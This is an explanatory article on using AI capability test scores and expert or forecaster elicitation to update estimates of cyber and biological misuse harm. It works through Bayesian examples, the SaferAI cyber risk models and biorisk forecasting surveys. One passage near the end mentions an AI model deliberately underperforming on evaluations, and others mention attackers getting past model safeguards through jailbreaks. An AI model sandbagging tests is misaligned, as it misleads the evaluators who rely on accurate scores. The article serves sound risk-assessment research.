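# How AI capability test scores can update estimates of real-world harm

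## What it takes to update a risk estimate from a test score

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers and outside institutes run these tests for skills that could help someone commit a crime or build a weapon, such as finding flaws in software or planning laboratory work. Each test yields a score, such as the share of tasks the model completed. Regulators and developers also want to know how much harm people will do with the model, and the score is indirect and very noisy evidence of that. How much the score should change an estimate of harm is a statistical question, and the answer depends on assumptions from outside the test.

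### Risk models and capability thresholds

A risk model is a structured calculation of expected harm, where "expected" means averaged over everything that might happen. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe the work as two exercises: laying out the causal steps that lead from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the result would be. For deliberate misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four factors:

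expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, a hundred criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $10 million of damage a year. If an AI model raised the success rate to 5% and changed nothing else, the damage would be $25 million, and the extra $15 million would be the AI's contribution. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a no-AI baseline in the same way and adds up the differences over several kinds of attack. AI could also change the other factors by drawing in new attackers or letting each one work faster.

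In most safety frameworks, companies skip this calculation. They name a capability, test for it, and require safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's April 2025 "High" level for cyber risk covers a model that automates complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, and Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk by the amount of harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

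This mismatch is why the statistical question matters in practice. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine cyber risk models on benchmarks such as Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They object that a company that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, add that capability thresholds class a model above the line as risky and one below it as safe, without giving a probability for either. Setting such a threshold still involves judging that a model above it would be too dangerous without safeguards. But the risk model behind that judgement is unwritten, so nobody can check it against a new test result.

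### One node, and what anyone can know about it

Analysts often draw a risk model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. Each node has probabilities for the values it might take. Any one quantity in the risk model is called a harm parameter, and the one that matters most here is the probability that an attack succeeds.

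Analysts can't look this parameter up, and measuring it directly would require a record of attacks made with a particular AI model, including failed attacks that no victim noticed. An unreleased model has no such record. Murray, Barrett and colleagues therefore use what they call key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that serve as indirect evidence. Their main example is benchmark scores, because benchmarks are cheap and analysts can run them on every new model.

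Two kinds of probability are easy to confuse here. The first is the success rate, which is the share of attempts that actually succeed, perhaps 3 in 100. The second is the probability that an analyst who doesn't know the success rate assigns to each possible value, such as 3 in 100 or 10 in 100. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) calls this second kind a subjective probability, a statement of what an assessor believes given the knowledge available. Test scores change the subjective probability but not the success rate itself.

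### A failed test, worked through

The arithmetic is easiest when the unknown has only two states. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model either has a dangerous capability or lacks it, and that before any testing an analyst estimates a 20% chance that it has the capability. This starting estimate is the prior. A model with the capability fails the test 30% of the time, perhaps because the testers prompted it badly, and a model without it fails 95% of the time. These two figures are the likelihoods, meaning the probabilities of the observed result, here a failure, given each possible state.

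The model fails the test. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 are capable, and 60 of those fail. The other 800 are incapable, and 760 of those fail. So 60 of the 820 models that fail are capable, or 7.3%. This is the posterior, the analyst's estimate after seeing the evidence. The failed test has lowered that estimate from 20% to about 7%, which is a real reduction but doesn't rule out that the model is capable.

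A pass would have moved the estimate much further. Among the same 1,000 models, 140 capable and 40 incapable ones pass, so a model that passes has a 78% probability of being capable. The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result for a capable model divided by its probability for an incapable one. This ratio is 70/5, or 14, for a pass and 30/95, or about 0.32, for a failure. A ratio of 1 would leave the estimate unchanged.

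Likelihood ratios are easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and multiplying by 0.32 gives 0.079, which is 7.3% again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1−p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above. With natural logarithms, the prior of 20% is −1.39, the failed test adds −1.15, and the result is −2.54. The test shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prior. An analyst with a prior of 2% would also move by −1.15 and end at 0.6%, a drop of 1.4 percentage points compared with 12.7 for the prior of 20%.

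Adding shifts is convenient when evidence comes in pieces, but it assumes that a capable model that fails one test is no more likely to fail another. If that holds, a second failed test with the same error rates would lower the 7.3% to 2.4%. It would not hold if both tests used the same poor prompting, and the second failure would then add little evidence.

The updated estimate in this example depends mostly on the 30% false-negative rate, which is how often capable models fail the test. If that rate were 60%, the same failed test would lower the estimate from 20% to only 14%. Testers rarely know the false-negative rate, and estimating it requires separate evidence.

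Turning a belief about capability into an estimate of harm also requires an estimate of how much the capability increases the success rate of attacks. If attacks by the hundred criminal groups in the earlier example succeed 5% of the time with a capable model and 2% of the time otherwise, expected damage is $13 million a year before the test, about $11 million after a failure, and about $22 million after a pass. The test doesn't measure either success rate, and repeating it wouldn't help, but the two rates determine how much the result changes expected damage. If they were equal, neither a pass nor a failure would change the estimate.

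Most unknowns can take more than two values, so the prior is a distribution over a range. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives an example from outside the study of harm. It uses the same wide bell curve as the prior for each of an AI agent's capabilities, combines these priors with the likelihood of the agent's answers on the items it attempted, and keeps the whole resulting distribution instead of a single score. When the items provide little information about a capability, its distribution stays wide, and that uncertainty carries into later estimates.

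### The direction of an expert's answer

Bayes' rule is the general form of the calculation with the 1,000 models. Write h for the harm parameter, s for the score, and read the upright bar as "given":

p(h | s) = p(s | h) × p(h) / p(s)

The left side is the posterior. The right side contains the likelihood, the prior, and the overall probability of seeing that score. For a fixed score, the likelihood viewed as a function of h is called the likelihood function. In the standard method, as Touzet and colleagues describe it, expert judgement is the prior, a new evaluation result is the data, and combining the two gives the posterior.

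In practice, experts usually estimate probabilities that assume a given benchmark result. Murray, Barrett and colleagues ask them to assume that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate, for example, the chance that a crime group with full access to that model could develop a given type of malware. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty, and the analysts interpolate between the estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues obtained the AI-related numbers in their cyber models the same way.

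The product is an elicited mapping from score to parameter, p(h | s), whereas a likelihood runs from parameter to score, p(s | h). Analysts understandably ask for the first, because a security specialist can picture what a gang would do with a model of known skill, but would probably struggle to say what a model would score on Cybench if gangs using it succeeded 5% of the time.

It is legitimate to use the mapping as it stands, by finding the score and reading off the parameter. It is a mistake to treat that parameter as fresh evidence and combine it with a prior. An expert who says "7%" about a model that failed the test has already taken into account how common dangerous capabilities are. If an analyst converts that 7% into odds, mistakes them for a likelihood ratio and applies them to the 20% prior, the result is 1.9%. This counts the prior twice and makes the model look almost four times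 safer than the evidence supports.

Bayes' rule also shows what it would take to turn the mapping into a likelihood:

p(s | h) = p(h | s) × p(s) / p(h)

The expert would also have to supply p(h), their belief about the parameter before hearing any score, and p(s), how probable each score seemed beforehand. Since p(h) is the average of the mapping over all scores, weighted by p(s), an expert who gives a complete mapping and p(s) doesn't need to give p(h) separately. If the analyst only wants to compare values of h for one observed score, p(s) cancels, and it is enough to divide the mapping by p(h).

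Without p(h) or p(s), the same expert answers can imply very different priors and tests. An expert might say that a model is capable with probability 7.3% if it fails and 77.8% if it passes. If the expert expected 82% of such models to fail, these answers imply the test described above, which capable models fail 30% of the time. If the expert expected only half to fail, the same answers imply a prior of 43% and a test that capable models fail 9% of the time. The mapping from test results to probabilities is identical in both cases. The elicitation question used by Murray, Barrett and colleagues asks for neither p(h) nor p(s). They estimate a baseline for each parameter, but that baseline is the value without AI, not a belief about an AI model that nobody has tested yet.

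### The chain from score to harm

Several unobserved quantities lie between the test and the harm parameter, which we have so far linked in a single step. Each step between them needs its own assumption.

| From | To | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Ability under test (θ) | The test items measure one underlying ability, and analysts know how large the measurement error is |
| Ability under test | Ability available to an attacker | Analysts can bound the elicitation gap (g): how much more capability attackers could draw from the model than its testers did |
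| Ability available to an attacker | Success in the field | Performance on test tasks carries over to real targets after a correction for field shift (t): how much easier the test is than a real attack |
| Success in the field, step by step | Success of the whole attack | Analysts know the chance of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded, and how the steps combine |

On the log-odds scale, g raises the estimate from the test and t lowers it. For the last link, Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the required steps, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

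Researchers who work on these links consider them unresolved. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, partly because the capabilities of frontier systems depend on prompting, connected tools and the software around them. Jackson and colleagues note that evaluations establish only lower bounds on what a model can do. To relate test results to real-world attacks, Anterola and colleagues draw on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an AI agent must carry out a 32-step attack. They call it the best public proxy available but say it does not directly estimate criminal success. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out malicious tasks, but lists theory linking such proxy tasks to real threats as work still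 to be done.

An analyst who leaves out a link is still making an assumption about it. Reading a test score directly as an attacker's chance of success assumes that g and t are both zero. Ignoring the elicitation gap makes the risk look too small, and ignoring the field shift makes it look too large, so without some estimate of each, the analyst cannot tell whether the overall estimate is too high or too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds it unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations under- or overestimate the risk, partly because they tend to test single tools rather than complete workflows.

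## How cyber risk models turn benchmark results into attack probabilities

SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, bases its cyber risk models on elicited mappings, so each security specialist must account for the elicitation gap, the field shift and any other relevant factors in a single judgement. Its researchers tried this on one step of one attack in a March 2025 pilot and extended it to nine complete attacks that December.

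### The pilot: one step of one attack

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a scenario in which a cybercrime group attacks an S&P 500 company. The group gets in with targeted phishing emails, installs malware, gains administrator rights, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the probability that the group develops and deploys working malware once the phishing has succeeded. The researchers picked this step because writing malware is close to ordinary coding, which several benchmarks test.

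The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks in which the solver has to break a piece of software to find a hidden string of text. Each task has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. The researchers chose five tasks with some connection to malware. The easiest, with a first solve time of 7 minutes, is to analyse a malicious script. The hardest, at 330 minutes, is to get past a web application firewall and run code on the server behind it.

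For each task, the experts assumed that it was the hardest one the model could solve. The researchers gave them a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters in another study had estimated as the criminals' chance of success without AI. The experts also assumed that the criminals had full access to the model and could use it however they liked.

Nine experts took part in the two-hour workshop. They spent 15 minutes on each task, half of it reading and making a first estimate, and the rest discussing and revising that estimate. Two experts left after the first hour. The other seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the questions, so only five people's answers remain for the three hardest tasks. The table shows the final answers in each of the two discussion groups, with a simple average in the last column.

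| Cybench task | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28, 29, 28, 28% | 25.5, 30, 25.5% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 45, 41, 35, 45% | 27, 28, 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 40, 32, 45% | 30, 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 60, 55, 60% | 33, 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 70, 70, 75% | 38, 38% | 58% |

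The researchers fitted a curve through these answers, giving less weight to tasks where the experts disagreed more. They report a success probability of 30–35% for models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% for a model that saturates Cybench, meaning it can solve nearly all of its tasks.

The last range, 40 to 65%, describes uncertainty about the average of the workshop's five final answers on the hardest task. Two of those answers were 38% and the other three were 70, 70 and 75%, so none falls within the range. Group B thought that such a model would multiply the criminals' odds of success by about 1.8, while Group A thought it would multiply them by about 7.6.

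Group A argued that many cybercrime groups have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that capture-the-flag tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. It also argued that few people know how to use a language model well inside a larger system. The members of each group heard one another's arguments before giving their final answers, so the five answers are probably closer to two independent opinions than to five.

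The experts also interpreted the question differently. Some asked how strong the victim's defences were and how much time the criminals had, or whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. One expert lowered their estimate from 45% to 40% between the 42-minute task and the 123-minute task, because the longer one looked tedious and seemed to need less creativity. Some participants, by contrast, felt they ought to raise their estimate with every task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues concluded that more capture-the-flag tasks wouldn't settle the disagreement, and that evaluators need tests that more closely resemble the real attack.

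### Nine complete attacks

The attackers in the December models range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments by phishing to a state's top cyber unit that steals missile designs from a defence contractor. Between these are models of data theft, ransomware, attacks that knock a service offline, and sabotage of electricity utilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that lists 14 objectives attackers pursue, to break each attack into steps, and then multiply the probabilities of the steps.

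The researchers needed a benchmark for each parameter. They looked at more than twenty cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the tasks were multiple-choice or needed another language model to grade the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench's tasks are real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Parameters that involve cryptography or creative tool use generally depend on Cybench, and those that involve exploiting production software depend on BountyBench.

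The method also needs the tasks ranked by difficulty. Cybench's first solve times give a ranking, but a noisy one, since a task can take a long time just because it is repetitive. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: by scoring each task, by estimating how long a person would need, by repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. They combined the four lists with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its position in each list, and compared part of the result with a human expert's ranking.

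For the human estimates, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. All nine worked on the same scenario, in which a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through its public web application and demands a ransom. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten parameters with five benchmark tasks for each, and gave ranges and reasons. The experts then discussed the results online, with superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) as moderators, and gave a second round of estimates. The process takes weeks or months, even though the researchers don't ask about parameters whose baseline is already 85% or higher.

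That is too slow for nine scenarios, so the researchers used simulated experts to produce the estimates for the other eight. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity experts and prompted it to answer as each one. They used a single round because a second didn't noticeably change the quality of the estimates. One human expert then checked all the simulated values for implausible ones.

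The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the annual damage many times with randomly drawn inputs. The researchers first turn each expert's best guess and range for a parameter into a probability distribution. In each run, the program picks an expert at random and draws one value for every parameter from that expert's distributions. Drawing all the values from one expert preserves any tendency to be pessimistic about several parameters at once. The spread of the results represents the experts' uncertainty about the parameters, but not the chance variation that makes attacks worse in some years than in others.

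### From a score to a place on the ladder

Before the risk model can run, someone has to use an AI model's benchmark results to identify "the hardest task it can solve". In their methodology paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues define this strictly as a task the AI model solves more than nine times out of ten, while also solving the easier tasks and mostly failing the harder ones, but real models' results don't fit this pattern so neatly.

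The best BountyBench result that Murray, Quarks and colleagues knew of in October 2025 came from OpenAI's Codex tool with the o3 model. It found the flaw in five tasks, which rank 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their list of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. To turn this result into a single level, they add up the five ranks, which gives 113. They then add up the ranks from 1 upwards and stop before the total exceeds 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105 and ranks 1 to 15 to 120, so the model gets level 14.

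The experts' estimates for level 14 therefore refer to a model that can solve only the 14 easiest tasks. The real system had solved just two of those, along with three much harder tasks. It is hard to tell whether level 14 overstates or understates the danger, because the system would give a criminal more help than the level suggests with the skill behind task 41, but less dependable help with simple jobs. The published results also count a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of three attempts, which the researchers acknowledge makes it look somewhat more capable than it would under their definition.

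The Cybench conversion also loses information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 20 tasks, so the researchers assume that it can solve the easiest 20 or so, up to a task that took people 45 minutes. In the nine-scenario models, they then round down to the nearest task that the experts considered, rather than interpolating between the experts' estimates. That was a 43-minute task for the simulated experts, who considered ten tasks per benchmark, but an 11-minute task for the human experts, who considered only five. The human experts' Cybench estimates for "current AI" therefore describe a considerably weaker model than the simulated experts' estimates do.

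A similar problem affects the human estimates that depend on BountyBench. The researchers round level 14 down to a task called librechat, which they rank 13th in their explanation but 16th in their list of selected tasks. If 16th is correct, librechat is above level 14, and they should have rounded down to the next lower task that the human experts considered, which ranks third. Because the experts considered only five tasks, a small ranking error can change the result a lot.

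### Where human and simulated experts disagree

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, and their probabilities agree well. Murray, Quarks and colleagues report that the simulated values were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. But for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts gave values up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk sometimes differ by more than a factor of ten. The gap grows as the benchmark tasks get harder.

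The human experts also became less certain as they considered more capable models, and they assigned a growing chance to very large damage. This makes sense because nobody has observed those models yet. The simulated experts' uncertainty did not consistently grow in this way. Their estimates sometimes fell when the hypothetical model improved, even though the prompt stated that it could do everything the weaker model could. One possible reason is that the estimates depended more on how relevant each task seemed to the step in question than on the task's place in the ranking.

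The human answers weren't always consistent either. One expert gave a value one third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every task. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some adjusted their ranges much more than others.

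Nobody knows the real values, so the human figures may be no more accurate than the simulated ones. But the disagreement matters for the overall results because eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of AI's effect. The models show more expected damage with the AI of October 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. If the simulated experts are too cautious about quantities in every scenario, most of the published totals are too low.

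The two exceptions are state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the models show AI reducing the expected damage. The simulated experts did argue that current tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But the researchers found another cause, which has nothing to do with attackers. The simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers the average. For quantities, the researchers use a distribution whose mean is

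(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

In an invented example, the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $20 million. The mean is about $4.1 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely value but gives a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the mean drops to $1 million. Expected damage falls by about three quarters, even though the expert thinks AI makes no difference to the typical attack.

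### Why estimated risk rises faster on BountyBench

The human experts' estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. Murray, Quarks and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. BountyBench might be more relevant to the parameters it informs, since it contains real flaws in real software. Or the five BountyBench tasks might cover a wider range of difficulty, so that the step from easiest to hardest represents a bigger gain in ability. The best models at the time scored much lower on BountyBench (12.5%) than on Cybench (about 55%), which fits the second explanation.

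The study can't separate the two, because the benchmarks inform different parameters. AI may simply help more with exploiting a web application than with the steps that depend on Cybench, whichever benchmark the experts saw. A fairer test would ask the same people to estimate the same parameter with each benchmark. Murray, Barrett and colleagues did something close to this with simulated experts, using models with known results on both benchmarks, and the two sets of estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This is some evidence that the benchmarks don't differ greatly in how informative they are, but it comes from simulated experts and covers only models that already existed.

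A ten-point gain on one benchmark is therefore not equivalent to a ten-point gain on the other, and saturation means something different on each.

### What the mapping takes for granted

**The hardest solved task represents all of a model's ability.** The experts are supposed to infer what else a model could do if it could solve a given task. During the ransomware discussion, though, some of them also considered what the tasks were about. They thought a BountyBench task involving a flaw in how a web server handles requests might help attackers break in more than some harder tasks would. Ranking tasks by difficulty doesn't show how relevant each one is to an attack. The researchers would like to combine several benchmarks for each parameter, but experts would then have to give an estimate for every combination of scores. The researchers suggest estimating an underlying ability from all the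 benchmarks and asking experts about that instead.

The risk models assume that criminals can use everything the AI is capable of, either by getting around its safeguards or by running an open model without any. Murray, Quarks and colleagues justify this on the grounds that people could still get past the safeguards of leading models, and they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. That factor should apply only to the increase that AI causes, since criminals without access are as likely to succeed as before. In the pilot, an AI model that could solve the hardest task raised the average estimate of the chance of success from 25% to 58%. If only half of the criminal groups could get access to it, the overall average would be about 42%.

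**The risk models assume that defences stay as they are.** They cover attackers' use of AI in detail but omit defenders' responses, because the researchers think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. That may be true for the small companies in the ransomware scenario. It is less convincing for estimates at saturation, which concern future AI models and so leave defenders more time to adapt. Some of the human experts also argued that once an attacker is inside a network, success depends mostly on how the victim has set up its security. For those steps, a better AI model might help an attacker less than its score suggests.

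**The benchmark is relevant to the step.** Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, yet the phishing scenario shows the largest increase of all nine with the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts explained the increase by saying that existing models can write personalised emails and collect information about victims, which neither benchmark measures. They seem to have used the score to work out roughly which generation of AI they were dealing with, then relied on what they knew about that generation. An estimate like this could be quite accurate, but would be unsafe to apply to a model with an unusual mix of skills, such as one trained specifically for hacking.

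The mapping also treats the benchmark score as an accurate measurement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that an elicitation gap, or an AI model that deliberately underperforms, would make every parameter in every scenario too low at once. If a risk model included this source of error, they expect it would outweigh all the others.

### Checking the estimates against events

Murray, Quarks and colleagues rely on experts because no data link a benchmark score to a change in any of these parameters. Even the baselines are uncertain, partly because attackers usually publicise only their successes. The researchers describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, but they think comparisons between scenarios can already help defenders set priorities. Those comparisons also warrant some caution because they depend mostly on simulated estimates.

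The checks so far mainly compare one set of judgements with another. Murray, Barrett and colleagues falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, along with the reasons given for those three, and sent all twelve to one reviewer, who objected to the three false ones. This is decent evidence that an expert reviewer catches large mistakes in the baseline, but it doesn't test the estimates of what AI adds. The agreement between simulated and human experts on probabilities doesn't test those estimates either, because both groups could be wrong in the same way.

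At least one of the models implies that once AI systems saturate BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks, in which the attackers both encrypt the victim's data and threaten to publish it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice, so the prediction could be checked. If no increase appeared, that would count against the model, though how strongly is debatable, since better defences or a police operation could hide a real effect. An increase would be just as hard to interpret, because AI capabilities and criminal activity are both constantly changing.

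The researchers therefore put more hope in uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. They plan to record their predictions before such studies report results. These studies cover only some of the scenarios, since nobody can run a realistic experiment on state spies attacking a defence contractor. They can also measure only existing models.

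## Asking forecasters what a test result would mean for harm

An analyst can also ask forecasters directly about the outcome of an attack instead of its steps. A forecaster estimates how likely a disaster is, then estimates it again assuming that an AI model has achieved a particular test result. The first estimate is meant to supply the prior that SaferAI's questions leave out, and the second has to account for everything between the test and the disaster. The analyst can compare the two to work out how much the result itself changed the forecaster's estimate.

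### Two estimates from one person

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Each person estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which a language model had reached a stated level of capability in early 2026.

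The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. That figure fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The generalists gave similar answers.

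Each of these pairs of numbers implies a likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which the test result multiplies the odds of an epidemic. A probability of 0.3% is odds of 0.00301, and 1.5% is odds of 0.01523, so the ratio is about 5.1. An expert with these two estimates believes that AI matching the virologists by early 2026 is about five times as likely if there will be an epidemic in 2028 as if there won't.

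The two estimates also limit how likely the expert can have thought the test result was. A forecast made before a test should be the average of the forecasts for each possible result, weighted by how probable each one is. If q is the chance of matching the virologists and r is the risk if AI fails to,

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Even if r were zero, q could be at most 20%. If q were 10%, r would be 0.17%. The estimates pass this check because the median respondent didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

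### Stated updates and actual ones

AI matched the virologists much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts' earlier answers reflected their real views, and they had learned nothing else important, their median estimate should then have risen to about 1.5%.

Some months later, the institute put a very similar question to a different panel. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median of 0.3% for 2028, even though its definition also included outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars of damage. This is only weak evidence that people update less than they say they will, because the two panels had different members and some of the second may not have heard about o3. Others may have decided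 that a test AI passed five years early can't have been as demanding as it looked. That would be sensible, but it would mean the 1.5% was partly a forecast about a harder test than the real one.

The second panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Its main job was to predict the results of a trial that measured whether AI helps novices with laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The panelists forecast how many novices would complete all three core tasks using only the internet, and how many would using both the internet and AI.

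| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to help a lot, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, although there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups are noisy. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and estimated the risk of an outbreak again. Nine raised their estimate, 26 lowered it and 30 kept it the same. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

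Converting those medians into odds gives a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which looks like mild evidence of safety, but the median of the 65 forecasters' individual likelihood ratios is exactly 1. When the forecasters are ranked from largest reduction to largest increase, the middle one is among the 30 who didn't change their forecasts. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes how a typical forecaster reacted. The same pattern appears among the 15 people whose trial forecasts were most accurate. Their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, even though eight of them didn't change their forecasts.

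The forecasters also disagreed less in the second survey than in the first. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the new information built consensus. But the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by then, so it's unclear how much of the added agreement came from the trial and how much from forecasters moving their estimates closer to the group's.

### How weak the implied link is

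The institute also asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of novices with AI succeeded, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. The estimate was 0.7% if 25% succeeded while the internet-only group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half succeeded.

Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the novices' odds of success by 19, but the forecast odds of an outbreak by only 4.4. At that rate, doubling the odds of success in the laboratory multiplies the odds of an outbreak by about 1.4. The forecasters expected a much closer relationship between the trial's tasks and the ability to build an influenza virus from start to finish. After the real result, they also cut their forecasts of that ability by notably more than their forecasts of an outbreak. The link between the trial's results and an outbreak therefore weakens mostly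 after the laboratory stage, because an outbreak also requires someone to want to cause an epidemic, obtain the materials and avoid getting caught.

Part of this may have a simpler explanation. The three medians lie almost on a straight line that starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of novices who succeed. (The line gives 1.2% for the last scenario instead of 1.3%.) Forecasters would produce this pattern if they thought that about 0.2 points of the risk had nothing to do with novices using AI. That part would include accidental laboratory leaks, which the survey also counted. When the success rate goes from 5% to 25%, the remaining risk would then rise from 0.1 to 0.5 points, also a fivefold increase. This is a guess, because group medians don't show how any individual reasons, but a survey could test it by asking about deliberate and accidental outbreaks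 separately.

Even the strongest of these updates is small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. In the first survey of the second panel, a quarter of people put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher. Moving someone from 0.005% to 1% would take a likelihood ratio of about 200. Three independent results as strong as matching the virologists would not be enough, and results from the same AI model are rarely independent. Two people can therefore agree exactly on how informative a test is and still disagree about whether the risk is worth worrying about.

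Forecasters may also react less to a real result than to an imagined one. The median forecaster predicted that 27% of novices with AI would succeed, then learned that 5% had. The forecasts for hypothetical results of 25% and 5% differ by a factor of 2.3, but the median forecast fell by a factor of only 1.5 after the real result. The comparison is loose because the hypothetical trial was set a year later and would use better models, but it is consistent with the muted response to o3.

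### When the starting estimate isn't a prior

An update gives a likelihood ratio only if the starting estimate allows for every result the test might have. The first biorisk survey meets this condition because its baseline is unconditional, but a 2026 study of computer worms (programs that copy themselves from one machine to another) doesn't meet it.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) focus on worms that destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that the two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017. Both used leaked American government exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The report calls these exploits elite because they work on more than ten million systems, give the attacker a high level of control, and don't need the victim to click on anything. Writing an elite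 exploit is the hardest part of making such a worm.

The survey describes a hypothetical study at the end of 2025 that finds AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts took part in the first wave, in July and August 2025. They read a 16-page summary of the research that left out the authors' own estimates, and they could not discuss their answers with each other. The authors recruited the experts partly for their availability, and some had already commented on drafts of the report.

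Respondents estimated the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. The imagined result raised the median expert's answer to 41%, about 3.5 times the baseline, and tripled the median superforecaster's to 15%. Measured in odds, the experts' increase is larger, at roughly 5.2 times, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal only when an event is rare.

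But the baseline in this survey assumes that AI stops improving, and the scenario with the new capability assumes that developers release the model for anyone to download, without safeguards. The ratio between these hypothetical scenarios is useful for estimating how much harm the capability would add, but it tends to exaggerate how much the test result would change a forecast that already allows for progress in AI. In the earlier example of a model that passes or fails a test, the likelihood ratio for a pass was 14, while the odds after a pass were 44 times the odds after a failure.

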